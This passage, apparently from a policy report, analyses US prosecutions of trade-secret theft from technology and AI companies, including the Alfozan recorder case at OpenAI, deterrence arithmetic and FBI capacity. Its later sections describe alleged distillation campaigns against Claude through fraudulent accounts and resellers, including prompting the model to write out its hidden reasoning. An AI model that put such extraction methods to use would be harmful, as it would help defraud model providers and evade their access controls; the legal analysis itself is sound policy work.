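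| Defendant | Counts of theft | Prison sentence | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding (AI data centres) | 7, after a trial | 1 day less than 12 months | About $189,000 |
| Anthony Levandowski (self-driving cars) | 1, after a guilty plea | 18 months, then a pardon | $756,499 |
| Chenguang Gong (missile detection) | 1, after a guilty plea | 46 months | $77,408 |

Gong got the longest sentence and owes the least restitution, so restitution is a poor guide to how seriously a judge takes a theft. His plea agreement set the intended loss at more than $3.5 million, which adds 18 levels to the offense level under the sentencing guidelines. The files' military purpose probably also counted against him, since judges may consider dangers that the loss table leaves out.

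Prosecutors got that result without an economic espionage conviction. Gong had applied several times to Chinese talent programmes, much as Ding did, but he pleaded guilty only to ordinary trade secret theft. A well-supported loss figure can add far more to a sentence than proof that a foreign government was involved.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan avoids most of these problems because prosecutors have not charged him with stealing a trade secret. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. OpenAI's cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates,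 although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept private conversations. To prove it, prosecutors must show that Alfozan planted the recorder on purpose and that the people in the room reasonably expected privacy. They do not have to show that:

- anyone discussed a trade secret, or that OpenAI took reasonable measures to protect one;
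- he meant someone to profit or OpenAI to suffer harm;
- a foreign government was involved;
- the recorder captured a single word.

Because the law covers attempts, prosecutors may be able to win without decrypting the recorder's contents. They mainly need to connect the recorder to Alfozan, and the camera footage may do that.

The simpler charge carries a lower maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The sentencing guidelines for interception do not depend on financial loss. They start at level 9 and add three levels if the motive was commercial. A first offender with a commercial motive would have a recommended sentence of 10 to 16 months. If prosecutors could show that he bugged the room to commit a more serious crime, the judge could use the guidelines for that crime.

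Prosecutors have raised a Saudi connection, but so far mainly to keep the former OpenAI engineer in jail. On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would flee. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. He had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their infant son on a flight three days after his arrest. Prosecutors say his wife and son later left without him, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

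Alfozan's lawyers have an innocent explanation for part of this. They say that the official is his wife's brother-in-law, and that his wife left because of a visa problem and plans to return, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays the *Wall Street Journal*. Prosecutors also say that the Saudi government paid for the original tickets for her and the baby. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and his next hearing was due on 17 November.

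Family contacts and plane tickets can justify detention, because a judge only has to find it more likely than not that a defendant would flee. But they would not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Alfozan was working for Saudi Arabia. The same US Attorney's office proved this about Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee. A San Francisco jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors had evidence that a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and that at least $300,000 followed. If agents found similar evidence about Alfozan, prosecutors could add the foreign-agent charge.

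### The engineers accused of taking secrets to Iran

In February 2026, federal prosecutors in Northern California announced charges against three Silicon Valley engineers, two of whom had worked at Google. Prosecutors accuse them of stealing trade secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies, and say some of the material reached Iran. The charges are conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. They do not include economic espionage, so prosecutors can tell the jury about Iran without proving that its government would benefit.

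Prosecutors allege that some of the copying was done by photographing computer screens. This leaves no record in a company's transfer logs, so prosecutors may have to rely on the photographs themselves and on data from phones. If that evidence is weak, the obstruction charge could help, because a jury may find it easier to judge whether someone destroyed evidence than whether a processor design was a trade secret. Obstruction carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for the theft.

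### No case about weights yet

Federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with stealing a model's weights. Ding took designs for data centres, the engineers in the Iran case are accused of taking processor secrets, and Alfozan's charge concerns conversations.

A case about weights would be easier to prove in some ways. If agents seized a suspect's server, experts could compare any weights on it with the company's. Models trained separately do not end up with the same billions of numbers, so a match would be close to conclusive evidence of copying. Further training would change the numbers, but usually not enough to hide where they came from. The company could also use its computing bills to show what the model cost to develop. That cost is much harder to show for a design that hundreds of engineers improved over ten years. If the suspect had not used the weights, the defence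 would still argue that the company had lost nothing.

Proving the thief's intent would be no easier. An engineer who copied the weights in March and first spoke to a foreign ministry in October would have the same defence as Ding.

### Which elements are hard to prove

| What prosecutors must prove | Evidence that works | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant copied the material | Transfer logs and files in his accounts | Easy for files, hard for photographs and memorised ideas |
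| It was a trade secret | The company's security rules and a few well-chosen documents | Usually easy for weights and designs |
| He meant someone other than the owner to profit | A job offer, a start-up or a pitch to investors | Easy if he had a business plan, hard if he only kept the files |
| He intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit | Contracts, payments or messages from the time of the theft | Hard |
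| How much loss he caused or intended (for the sentence) | Lost sales or a buyer's offer | Hard if nobody used the secret |

Benefit to a foreign government is hard to prove partly because the best evidence is usually in that government's files, and it will not hand them over. Prosecutors must instead rely on what the defendant said and wrote. Those statements can be weak evidence, because a founder looking for money will often tell investors that his product serves national policy, even if he has never met an official.

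Prosecutors would usually do better to charge theft of trade secrets, and to add economic espionage only when they have a contract, payment or message from the time of the theft. In Ding's case, the espionage counts took up much of the trial and most of the arguments after it but added nothing to his sentence.

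## How likely a thief is to be caught, and whether that deters

A conviction punishes one thief, but it protects other companies only if it makes other people think twice. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition for this in 1968. The threat of punishment deters a theft when

*p × S > G*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *S* is its severity and *G* is what the thief expects to gain. All three are the thief's own estimates. Someone who feels sure that nobody will notice puts *p* at zero, and a longer sentence makes no difference to him.

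For a theft from an AI company, *p* depends on five steps. For the thief to go to prison, the company must detect the theft and report it, the FBI must identify him, agents must arrest him, and prosecutors must convict him.

### An insider and an intelligence officer

The table applies this to an engineer who lives in the United States and to a foreign intelligence officer who hacks the company from his own country's capital. Each figure is the chance that a step happens if the earlier steps have happened.

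| Step | Engineer in the US | Officer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects the theft | 50% | 30% |
| It tells the FBI | 50% | 50% |
| Investigators identify the thief and charge him | 60% | 30% |
| Agents arrest him | 90% | 2% |
| A court convicts him | 80% | 80% |
| All five | About 11% | About 0.07% |

Only the conviction figure has much data behind it. About 78% of the closed Economic Espionage Act (EEA) cases that Fang and Li studied ended without a dismissal or an acquittal. The other figures are guesses, but the result depends less on their exact values than on multiplying them together. Even though no single step gives the engineer better than even odds of escaping, his overall chance of avoiding conviction is roughly 89%.

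Suppose a thief expects to make $1 million from the theft, and a conviction would cost him $3 million in lost earnings, legal fees and time in prison. With a 10.8% chance of conviction, his expected punishment is about $324,000, which is too little to deter him. Doubling the punishment would raise that to $648,000, still less than his expected gain. If the company instead became 90% likely to detect the theft and 90% likely to report it, his chance of conviction would rise to 35% and his expected punishment to $1.05 million, just enough to deter him.

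In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people far more than the length of the sentence. If he is right, Google's failure to notice Linwei Ding's copying for a year and a half may weaken deterrence more than the shortness of his sentence, which was less than a year. Companies can provide some deterrence themselves, because an engineer they catch loses his job whether or not they call the FBI.

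The officer's superiors decide whether to steal, and they don't go to prison. Even if they valued his freedom at $10 million, the expected punishment would be about $7,000.

### Thefts that nobody notices

OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room within days, but nobody knows what share of thefts companies detect, because the ones they miss are not counted.

Court records cover only the people who get caught. In *The Criminalization of the Theft of Trade Secrets*, Searle (2012) counted 147 EEA defendants from 1996 to 2008 and found that 76% were insiders. This could mean that insiders commit most thefts, or that they are easier to catch. In *United States V. Spy*, a student thesis that drew on spies' own accounts, Moore (2011) concluded that the people caught under the act are not trained spies and that professionals know how to avoid detection. A student thesis deserves little weight,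 but this conclusion is plausible. If it is right, we can learn very little about theft by foreign intelligence services from the convictions of engineers.

### Why companies stay silent

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report carried by The Star, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and the executives believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

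That belief was a poor reason not to call the FBI, which is much better able than a company to find out who a hacker works for. A private hacker can also sell what he finds to a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and says the concerns he raised were not the reason.

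OpenAI responded very differently in 2026, after a recorder was found in one of its conference rooms. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company used its own AI models to study the recorder and trace it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, and referred the matter to the FBI. It also put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. Agents arrested him nine days after the recorder was found.

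OpenAI may have become more willing to report incidents, but the second one was also much easier to report. The company had a suspect whom agents could arrest, a device to hand over and no sign that he had taken weights or code. Reporting the 2023 incident would have meant admitting a successful theft with little prospect of an arrest. If other companies think the same way, the FBI will hear mostly about failed thefts.

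Companies have reasons to stay silent about a theft besides the fear that a trial will expose the secret. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) lists embarrassment, lost goodwill and damage to business relationships. The IP Commission (2017), a private American body that studies intellectual property theft, adds the fear that investors will stay away or the company's market value will fall.

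The evidence on share prices is mixed. An early study by Carr and Gorman found that victims' shares fell by 0.89% on the day a theft became public, but it covered only 11 cases. Searle and Vivian examined 103 announcements of EEA cases. They compared each company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements, from five days before the announcement to five days after. The average difference was between -0.04% and -0.15%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

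Some groups of companies did worse in Searle and Vivian's data. Shares fell by about 2.4% when the secret was worth at least $12 million, by 1.2% to 1.6% at companies that spent heavily on research, and by 6% to 7% when another company was among the defendants. The last figure comes from only seven cases. Searle and Vivian tested 15 characteristics in several ways, so a few of these differences could be due to chance. But an AI company that lost its best model's weights would belong to the first two groups, so its fear for its share price has some basis.

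Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, report lasting falls in victims' share returns after the spying began and after it became public. Both teams could study only thefts that came to light. Companies that expected the worst reaction may have kept quiet, in which case reporting a theft costs more than either team could measure.

### How many agents are available

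Reporting a theft helps only if someone has time to investigate it. Since January 2025, the FBI has moved a large part of its workforce to immigration work. The Intercept's *FBI Redirected a Quarter of Staff to Target Immigrants* (2026), based on the bureau's records, reports that 279 employees were working on immigration before President Trump took office and more than 6,500 were by September 2025. Of the FBI's 38,000 employees, 9,161 had worked on it at some point in those months.

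Those records do not separate agents from other staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. national security offices, weakened by firings, confront Mideast war* (2026) reports that about 25% of agents were assigned to immigration enforcement in October 2025. The Daily Herald reports that this figure comes from data obtained by Senator Mark Warner and counts only agents who spent at least half their time on immigration enforcement. It also reports that some of these agents came from cybercrime and counterintelligence.

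*FBI plans to shift agents from immigration enforcement to counterterrorism* (Faulders, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the FBI planned to move potentially thousands of agents from immigration back to cyber threats and counterterrorism after American strikes on Iran. If it did, others must have replaced them, because more staff were working on immigration in September than in May.

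The FBI can replace lost staff more easily than lost experience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Director Kash Patel fired about a dozen agents and staff in late February 2026, and the FBI confirmed that three of them had expertise on Iran. That same month, prosecutors announced the Iran-related case against three Silicon Valley engineers. There is no evidence that the firings damaged that case, but when agents leave, the FBI loses the trust they built with their sources, and a new agent can need years to rebuild it.

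The FBI replies that its counterintelligence arrests rose by 35% in 2025. This is a point in its favour, though the figure does not show how many of those arrests concerned trade secrets. Arrests also lag behind staffing, because an arrest in 2025 can result from an investigation that began in 2022. Counterintelligence squads were reportedly still losing staff in October 2026, so the full effect of the losses on arrests may not have appeared yet.

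Trade-secret cases were rare even before these changes, at about 10 to 15 a year across the whole American economy. The quick arrest at OpenAI shows that the FBI can still act fast when a famous company asks for help. A shortage of agents is more likely to hurt a start-up that has confusing logs and no suspect.

### What happens to thieves who stay abroad

In 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but none of them has ever faced an American court. Even an ally can refuse to hand over a suspect. In 2001, prosecutors charged Takashi Okamoto, a Japanese scientist, with taking research materials from the Cleveland Clinic, and Searle notes that Japan refused to extradite him. A Tokyo court had found too little reason to think he meant to benefit the Japanese research institute that hired him.

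Suspects abroad are sometimes caught when they travel. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to get secrets about jet engine fan blades from an engineer at GE Aviation. The company worked with the FBI, and Xu was arrested in 2018 when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, but he went home in a prisoner exchange two years later, so even a captured officer may not serve his full sentence.

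For everyone else, the punishment is mostly a restriction on travel. An indicted engineer in Shanghai cannot safely visit Italy, where police arrested the alleged hacker Xu Zewei, and foreign companies may not want to hire him. These limits may matter a lot to a young researcher who hopes for an international career, but they probably matter little to an intelligence officer, whose government can give him a new name or a desk job.

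### Whether the Economic Espionage Act has reduced theft

No study appears to have measured whether the EEA reduced theft. A rise in prosecutions could mean more theft or better policing, and nobody has a count of all thefts to compare with the number of cases. A researcher would need to compare something like two similar groups of companies, only one of them protected by the act, but Congress applied it to the whole country at once.

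Searle argues that the act should help in theory, because if prison deters thieves, companies can spend less on precautions and rivals have more reason to work out a product's secrets by lawful means. But she leaves open whether it has worked. Moore concluded that the act does deter some theft, mainly from smaller companies whose secrets are not valuable enough to justify the risk. She thought large corporations could gain so much from spying that the penalties would not stop them. By that reasoning, the act would do least for the leading AI companies, whose secrets are among the most valuable.

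Kao and Tadepalli provide better evidence on a related question, how much theft harms its victims. They collected 164 cases of attempted economic espionage against American companies, 79% attributed to China, and compared the victims with other companies in the same industries before and after the spying began. When thieves delivered the secret to someone, the victim's revenue fell by about 40% within five years, relative to the other companies. They found no such fall in the 38 cases where the theft failed.

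A 40% loss seems very large for a single theft, especially since many victims were among the three biggest companies in their industry. Companies with weak security might be more likely both to lose secrets and to decline for other reasons. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge this possibility, though they found no significant differences between the two groups of victims beforehand.

The loss may also be smaller in AI, because few industries replace their technology faster. The study found the worst damage in industries that spend relatively little on research, and suggests that a stolen technology matters less where new ones soon replace it.

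### What East Germany gained from spying

The best evidence on how much a thief gains comes from the Cold War. The foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of the information its informants sent back. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to test whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts.

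*The benefits of industrial espionage*, published by the Barcelona School of Economics, describes a database of 189,725 items received between 1970 and 1989, each with keywords. The economists used the keywords to match items to industries, then compared the flow of information into each industry with the change in its productivity gap. The result held when they accounted for research spending and international trade.

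The published version estimates that, without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If the true ratio was 30%, for example, it would have been 26%. A small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain, which was largest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West.

The spying was also extremely cheap. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank on technology policy, cites the study's 2017 draft for a return of more than 500 to 1, on a programme that cost €11 million and created about €5.8 billion. Even if the true cost was ten times higher, the return would still be over 50 to 1. The risk that one of its agents might go to prison will not deter a government that expects anything like this return, because, in Becker's terms, *G* is enormous and *p × S* is close to zero.

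The finding about high-quality items suggests that agents deciding which AI cases to pursue should consider the quality of the stolen material before its volume, since one working training method may be worth more than thousands of routine documents. The finding about catching up is less comforting, because a Chinese AI company a few months behind the leaders has the chips and engineers to use what it steals, much as East Germany's stronger industries did.

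The comparison is limited because East Germany had a planned economy and faced trade embargoes, so it could not buy much of what it stole. An AI company today can download good models and read published research, which leaves less for theft to add. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying of espionage, "It's a way to keep up." The spying seemed to reduce East Germany's own research, and the country struggled to build advanced memory chips. Stolen model weights would be an exception for a while, because a thief can simply run them.

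The thief's gain is also a poor measure of the victim's loss. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that East and West German companies hardly competed with each other, so the spying may have cost West Germany little. American and Chinese AI companies do compete, so the same reasoning does not apply to them.

### Where the $600 billion figure comes from

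The IP Commission estimated in 2017 that theft by all countries causes losses of $225 billion to $600 billion a year. Calls for more enforcement often cite this range and credit it to the FBI, probably because the FBI has repeated it in its own warnings. The petition *Remind DOJ & FBI to Protect AI Innovation* credits the range to the FBI, and The Cipher Brief credits the FBI with an estimate that Chinese theft costs American companies nearly $600 billion a year.

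| Part of the estimate | Amount a year | How the commission got it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29–41 billion | Assumed that 20% of fake goods replaced a genuine sale |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | Took 0.1% of American GDP |
| Stolen trade secrets | $180–540 billion | Took 1% to 3% of American GDP |

Trade secrets make up about 80% of the low total and 90% of the high one, so both totals depend mostly on the 1% to 3% range. The commission took that range from a 2014 report by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe, an organisation that promotes intellectual property protection. Passman (2014), who led CREATe, told the Senate that the two organisations had used proxies such as fraud, corruption, copyright theft and black markets. They did not add up actual thefts of trade secrets. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* quotes the economist Stephen Roach, who said it takes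 "a rather large leap of faith" to get from such data to the commission's figure.

China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019) shows how people came to cite the $600 billion figure as the loss from Chinese theft alone, even though it included counterfeit goods and pirated software from all countries. The true loss could still be very large. The commission was right that victims hide thefts or never discover them, and its method can't rule out a loss higher than its estimate.

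Even a perfect estimate of total losses would not show what enforcement is worth, because that depends on how much theft enforcement prevents. Suppose trade-secret theft costs $200 billion a year and Congress gives the FBI another $100 million to fight it. The money is well spent if the extra agents reduce theft by 0.1%, which saves $200 million, but a 0.01% reduction saves only $20 million, less than the added funding. Nobody knows which reduction is closer to the truth.

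The estimate for trade secrets is a fixed share of GDP, so it rises whenever the economy grows. Even if the FBI stopped every theft, the formula would still produce a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. The estimate also predates the current AI industry, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss falls on AI companies.

### What a case can achieve without deterring anyone

Supporters of enforcement reasonably reply that an investigation can be worthwhile even if no future thief hears about it.

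The most direct benefit of enforcement is that it can stop a theft before it does harm. If agents stop an engineer at the airport before he hands over the files, they prevent the harm from that theft, whatever sentence he later receives. Kao and Tadepalli's evidence supports this. When a theft failed because the secrets never reached a buyer, the victim suffered no measurable loss of revenue. The company rather than the FBI may have stopped the thief in some of those cases, so the finding shows the value of stopping a theft but not how often agents do it.

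Disrupting a foreign intelligence service is harder. The IP Commission called the 2014 charges against the Chinese officers "largely symbolic", but thought they had probably dispersed the hackers from their unit. It also reported that the volume of Chinese hacking may have fallen from about that time, for unclear reasons, and that the hackers may have become more selective and discreet. Fewer but more skilful attacks could easily be worse for an AI company.

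An investigation can also produce intelligence. Agents who search a suspect's phone may learn who recruited him, what the buyer wanted and which other companies the same people have approached. According to ABC News, Alfozan allegedly left a bag containing a second recording device in another room at OpenAI. Other companies can learn what to look for from a discovery like that, but only if the FBI shares it, and prosecutors often prefer to keep evidence private until trial.

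Public attribution, in which a government formally names the state behind a theft, is useful mainly because it helps the government take other measures. The 2014 charges gave American diplomats specific accusations to put to China, which promised the following year to stop hacking for commercial gain. An indictment can also support sanctions against the company that bought the secret. However, a detailed indictment shows the hackers how investigators found them.

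These benefits justify some cases that deterrence cannot, including cases against people who will never stand trial. But they are hard to verify. An agency can claim that it disrupted a theft even when the charges collapse, and the physicist Xiaoxing Xi was charged although there had been no theft. When the FBI claims to have disrupted a theft, it should be able to show afterwards what the suspect had, who was going to get it and what the arrest prevented.

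## Whether copying a model through its answers is theft

American officials accuse six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy what American models can do. Prosecutors would struggle to charge this as trade-secret theft, because it is unclear whether the copier ever obtains a secret.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. Its engineers write 100,000 bug-fixing tasks and send them to a stronger model (the teacher). They collect the answers, discard the ones that fail a test, and train their own model (the student) on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's answers.

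The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. The student attempts each task many times, and the engineers use the teacher's grades as rewards in further training.

In the original version of the technique, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. After the words "the sky is", for example, a teacher might give "blue" an 80% chance and "clear" 10%, which is much more information than the single word "blue". Companies that sell access to their best models usually return text with few or none of the probabilities, so an outsider has to ask more questions to learn the same amount.

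The number of questions can still be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

Unlike a thief who copies the weights, a distiller gets only a model that behaves similarly on the kinds of questions it asked. It also needs a reasonably good model of its own to start from, and the chips and engineers to train it.

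### Anthropic's allegations

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about competitors who distill another company's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

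| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
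| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Account data, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got around this through resellers, who run large networks of fake accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

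Outsiders have to take Anthropic's claims largely on trust, because it published a summary rather than the account records. The claims are specific enough for an investigator with a subpoena to check. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the allegations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to senators and White House officials. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude in about two months.

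### The September advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described distillation as the core of how these companies build models and said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training a model left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

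The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Knowing about a campaign is much less than directing it, and such knowledge would do little to support a charge of economic espionage. That charge had just failed against Linwei Ding.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying they had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. It also complained that some American companies impose unfair geographic restrictions on their customers.

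The ministry's defence of distillation does not address the charge of using fake accounts. Its point about American companies is also weak, because the Chinese models it was referring to are openly available, and an American company can usually use them without lying to anyone.

### Trade secrets

A trade-secret case depends on two questions: whether the distiller obtained a secret, and whether it used improper means.

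Reverse engineering is a proper means of acquiring a trade secret under federal law, so a carmaker may buy a rival's car, take it apart and build a competing one. Tishler (2026), a practising lawyer, accepts in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that paying to query a public model looks similar. But the statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means, and opening accounts under false names is clearly misrepresentation. If Anthropic's allegations are true, the accusers should win on whether the means were improper.

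It is harder to show that the distiller obtained a secret. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, mainly objects that anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The weights are secret, but the distiller never receives them.

Tishler's best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a civil case about life insurance quotes. Anyone could get a quote from Compulife's website, but the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million in four days. The federal appeals court for Florida and neighbouring states held that taking so many could be improper even though each quote was public. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj replies that the case was about copying a proprietary database and marks the outer limit of the trade-secret argument.

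Sokhansanj seems to be right about *Compulife*. The quotes in that case came from an existing database, so collecting enough of them reproduced a large part of it. But a model generates each answer on request, and no number of answers adds up to a copy of its weights. Tishler also describes a broader theory, in which the secret is everything the model learned in its expensive training that the company offers only under controlled access. If that were enough, a carmaker could claim that the way its car handles is a secret, and the right to reverse engineer would mean very little.

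Hidden reasoning is the strongest candidate for a stolen secret. Many models work through a problem in text that the user sees only in summary or not at all. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Claude may have produced a new explanation rather than the hidden text, in which case the secret has not leaked. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning, and that such evidence would change the case. Two months later, the three agencies accused MiniMax of extracting reasoning data. If investigators could match what MiniMax collected with Anthropic's records of the hidden reasoning, prosecutors would have a much better argument.

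According to Tishler, no court has published a decision on whether distillation is trade-secret theft. A criminal trial would be a poor place to settle the question, since judges tend to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. A civil suit would let a court decide it without putting anyone at risk of prison.

Treating distillation as theft would also affect people who had no part in it. Tishler imagines a start-up that builds a product on a free model and later learns that the model's makers had distilled it from someone else's. The Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply to people who use a secret when they had reason to know that someone obtained it improperly. The September advisory would make it hard for a start-up using one of the six companies' models to claim that it had no warning.

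### Computer fraud and wire fraud

Prosecutors have a better case if they charge a distiller for how it got access than for the copying itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not normally cover a customer who only breaks the terms of service, but Sokhansanj argues that it may cover one who uses false accounts or proxies to get back in after the company has cut off access.

The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), holding that a company broke the law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. An AI company can therefore strengthen a future prosecution by explicitly banning a suspected distiller in writing.

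Wire fraud may fit even better, because it requires neither a secret nor a ban. A Chinese company that hides its nationality to buy a service the seller does not offer to Chinese companies has lied about something that matters to the sale. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not show that a fraud was meant to cause the victim a financial loss, so it would not be enough for the buyer to answer that it paid the full price.

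To prove fraud, prosecutors must still show that the buyer sought money or property. The model's answers and the computing time needed to produce them probably qualify, since customers pay for both. A defence lawyer would argue that the company lost only the right to choose its customers. The Supreme Court has been sceptical of fraud cases based on that kind of interest, so the outcome is uncertain.

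Resellers complicate both charges. If a reseller opened the fake accounts and a Chinese AI company bought access from it, prosecutors would have to prove that the AI company knew about the deception, so the reseller would be much easier to convict.

### Contract and copyright

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using a model's answers to build competing models. But breaking a contract is not a crime, the company may not know who is behind an account, and Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments.

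A strict rule would also catch American companies. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other companies' AI to check one's own. Tishler points out that checking a model against a rival's answers looks much like distilling the rival's model, because both involve sending many structured questions and saving the replies. To win, the rival would have to prove that the answers were used for training.

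Copyright gives a model's owner almost no protection against distillation. It does not copy the software's code, and most of the model's answers have no copyright to infringe because American law does not recognise an AI system as an author. Sokhansanj also rules out patents, since a distiller does not necessarily use any patented method.

### Whether AI companies can complain

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that media organisations, artists and others are suing American AI companies over this. When Anthropic's complaints about Chinese rivals became news, many people pointed out the irony, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

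The companies can reply that reading published work differs from lying to get a service. In 2025, Judge William Alsup, who also presided over the Waymo case, made a similar distinction in a lawsuit that authors had brought against Anthropic. He ruled that training on books the company had bought was lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. By the same reasoning, a distiller may be free to learn from a model's answers, but not to obtain them through fake accounts.

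This reply justifies punishing fraud, but not giving companies ownership of what their models write. Sokhansanj argues that power in the industry would become more concentrated if the leading companies could learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from their models. That seems right. A company that relies on a broad freedom to learn from published work has a weak claim to a new law that denies others that freedom.

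### How much distillation helps

The case for government action also depends on how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. According to AsiaOne, one American official said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

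The amount of text involved is small compared with a model's training data. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February allegations contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they totaled 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. Distilled answers therefore cannot replace the bulk of a model's training, but they could still matter a lot in the last stages, when engineers use small amounts of carefully chosen material to improve particular skills.

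DeepSeek's share of the exchanges is some evidence for the sceptics' view. Sokhansanj notes that it was by far the smallest of the three, although DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and the September advisory accuses DeepSeek of also distilling OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models.

The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, as Johnson reported in July (*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Braden Hancock, an AI researcher quoted by SiliconANGLE, said that Fable had been public only since 1 July and that nobody could distil it, train a model and release the result in two weeks. This timing makes it very unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but two weeks might be enough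 for a final round of training on a nearly finished model.

The most useful evidence is what happened when American companies made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.AI relied significantly on distillation. But this is one anonymous account of one delay, and large models are often late for other reasons. Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, which it says performs as well as models about three times the size.

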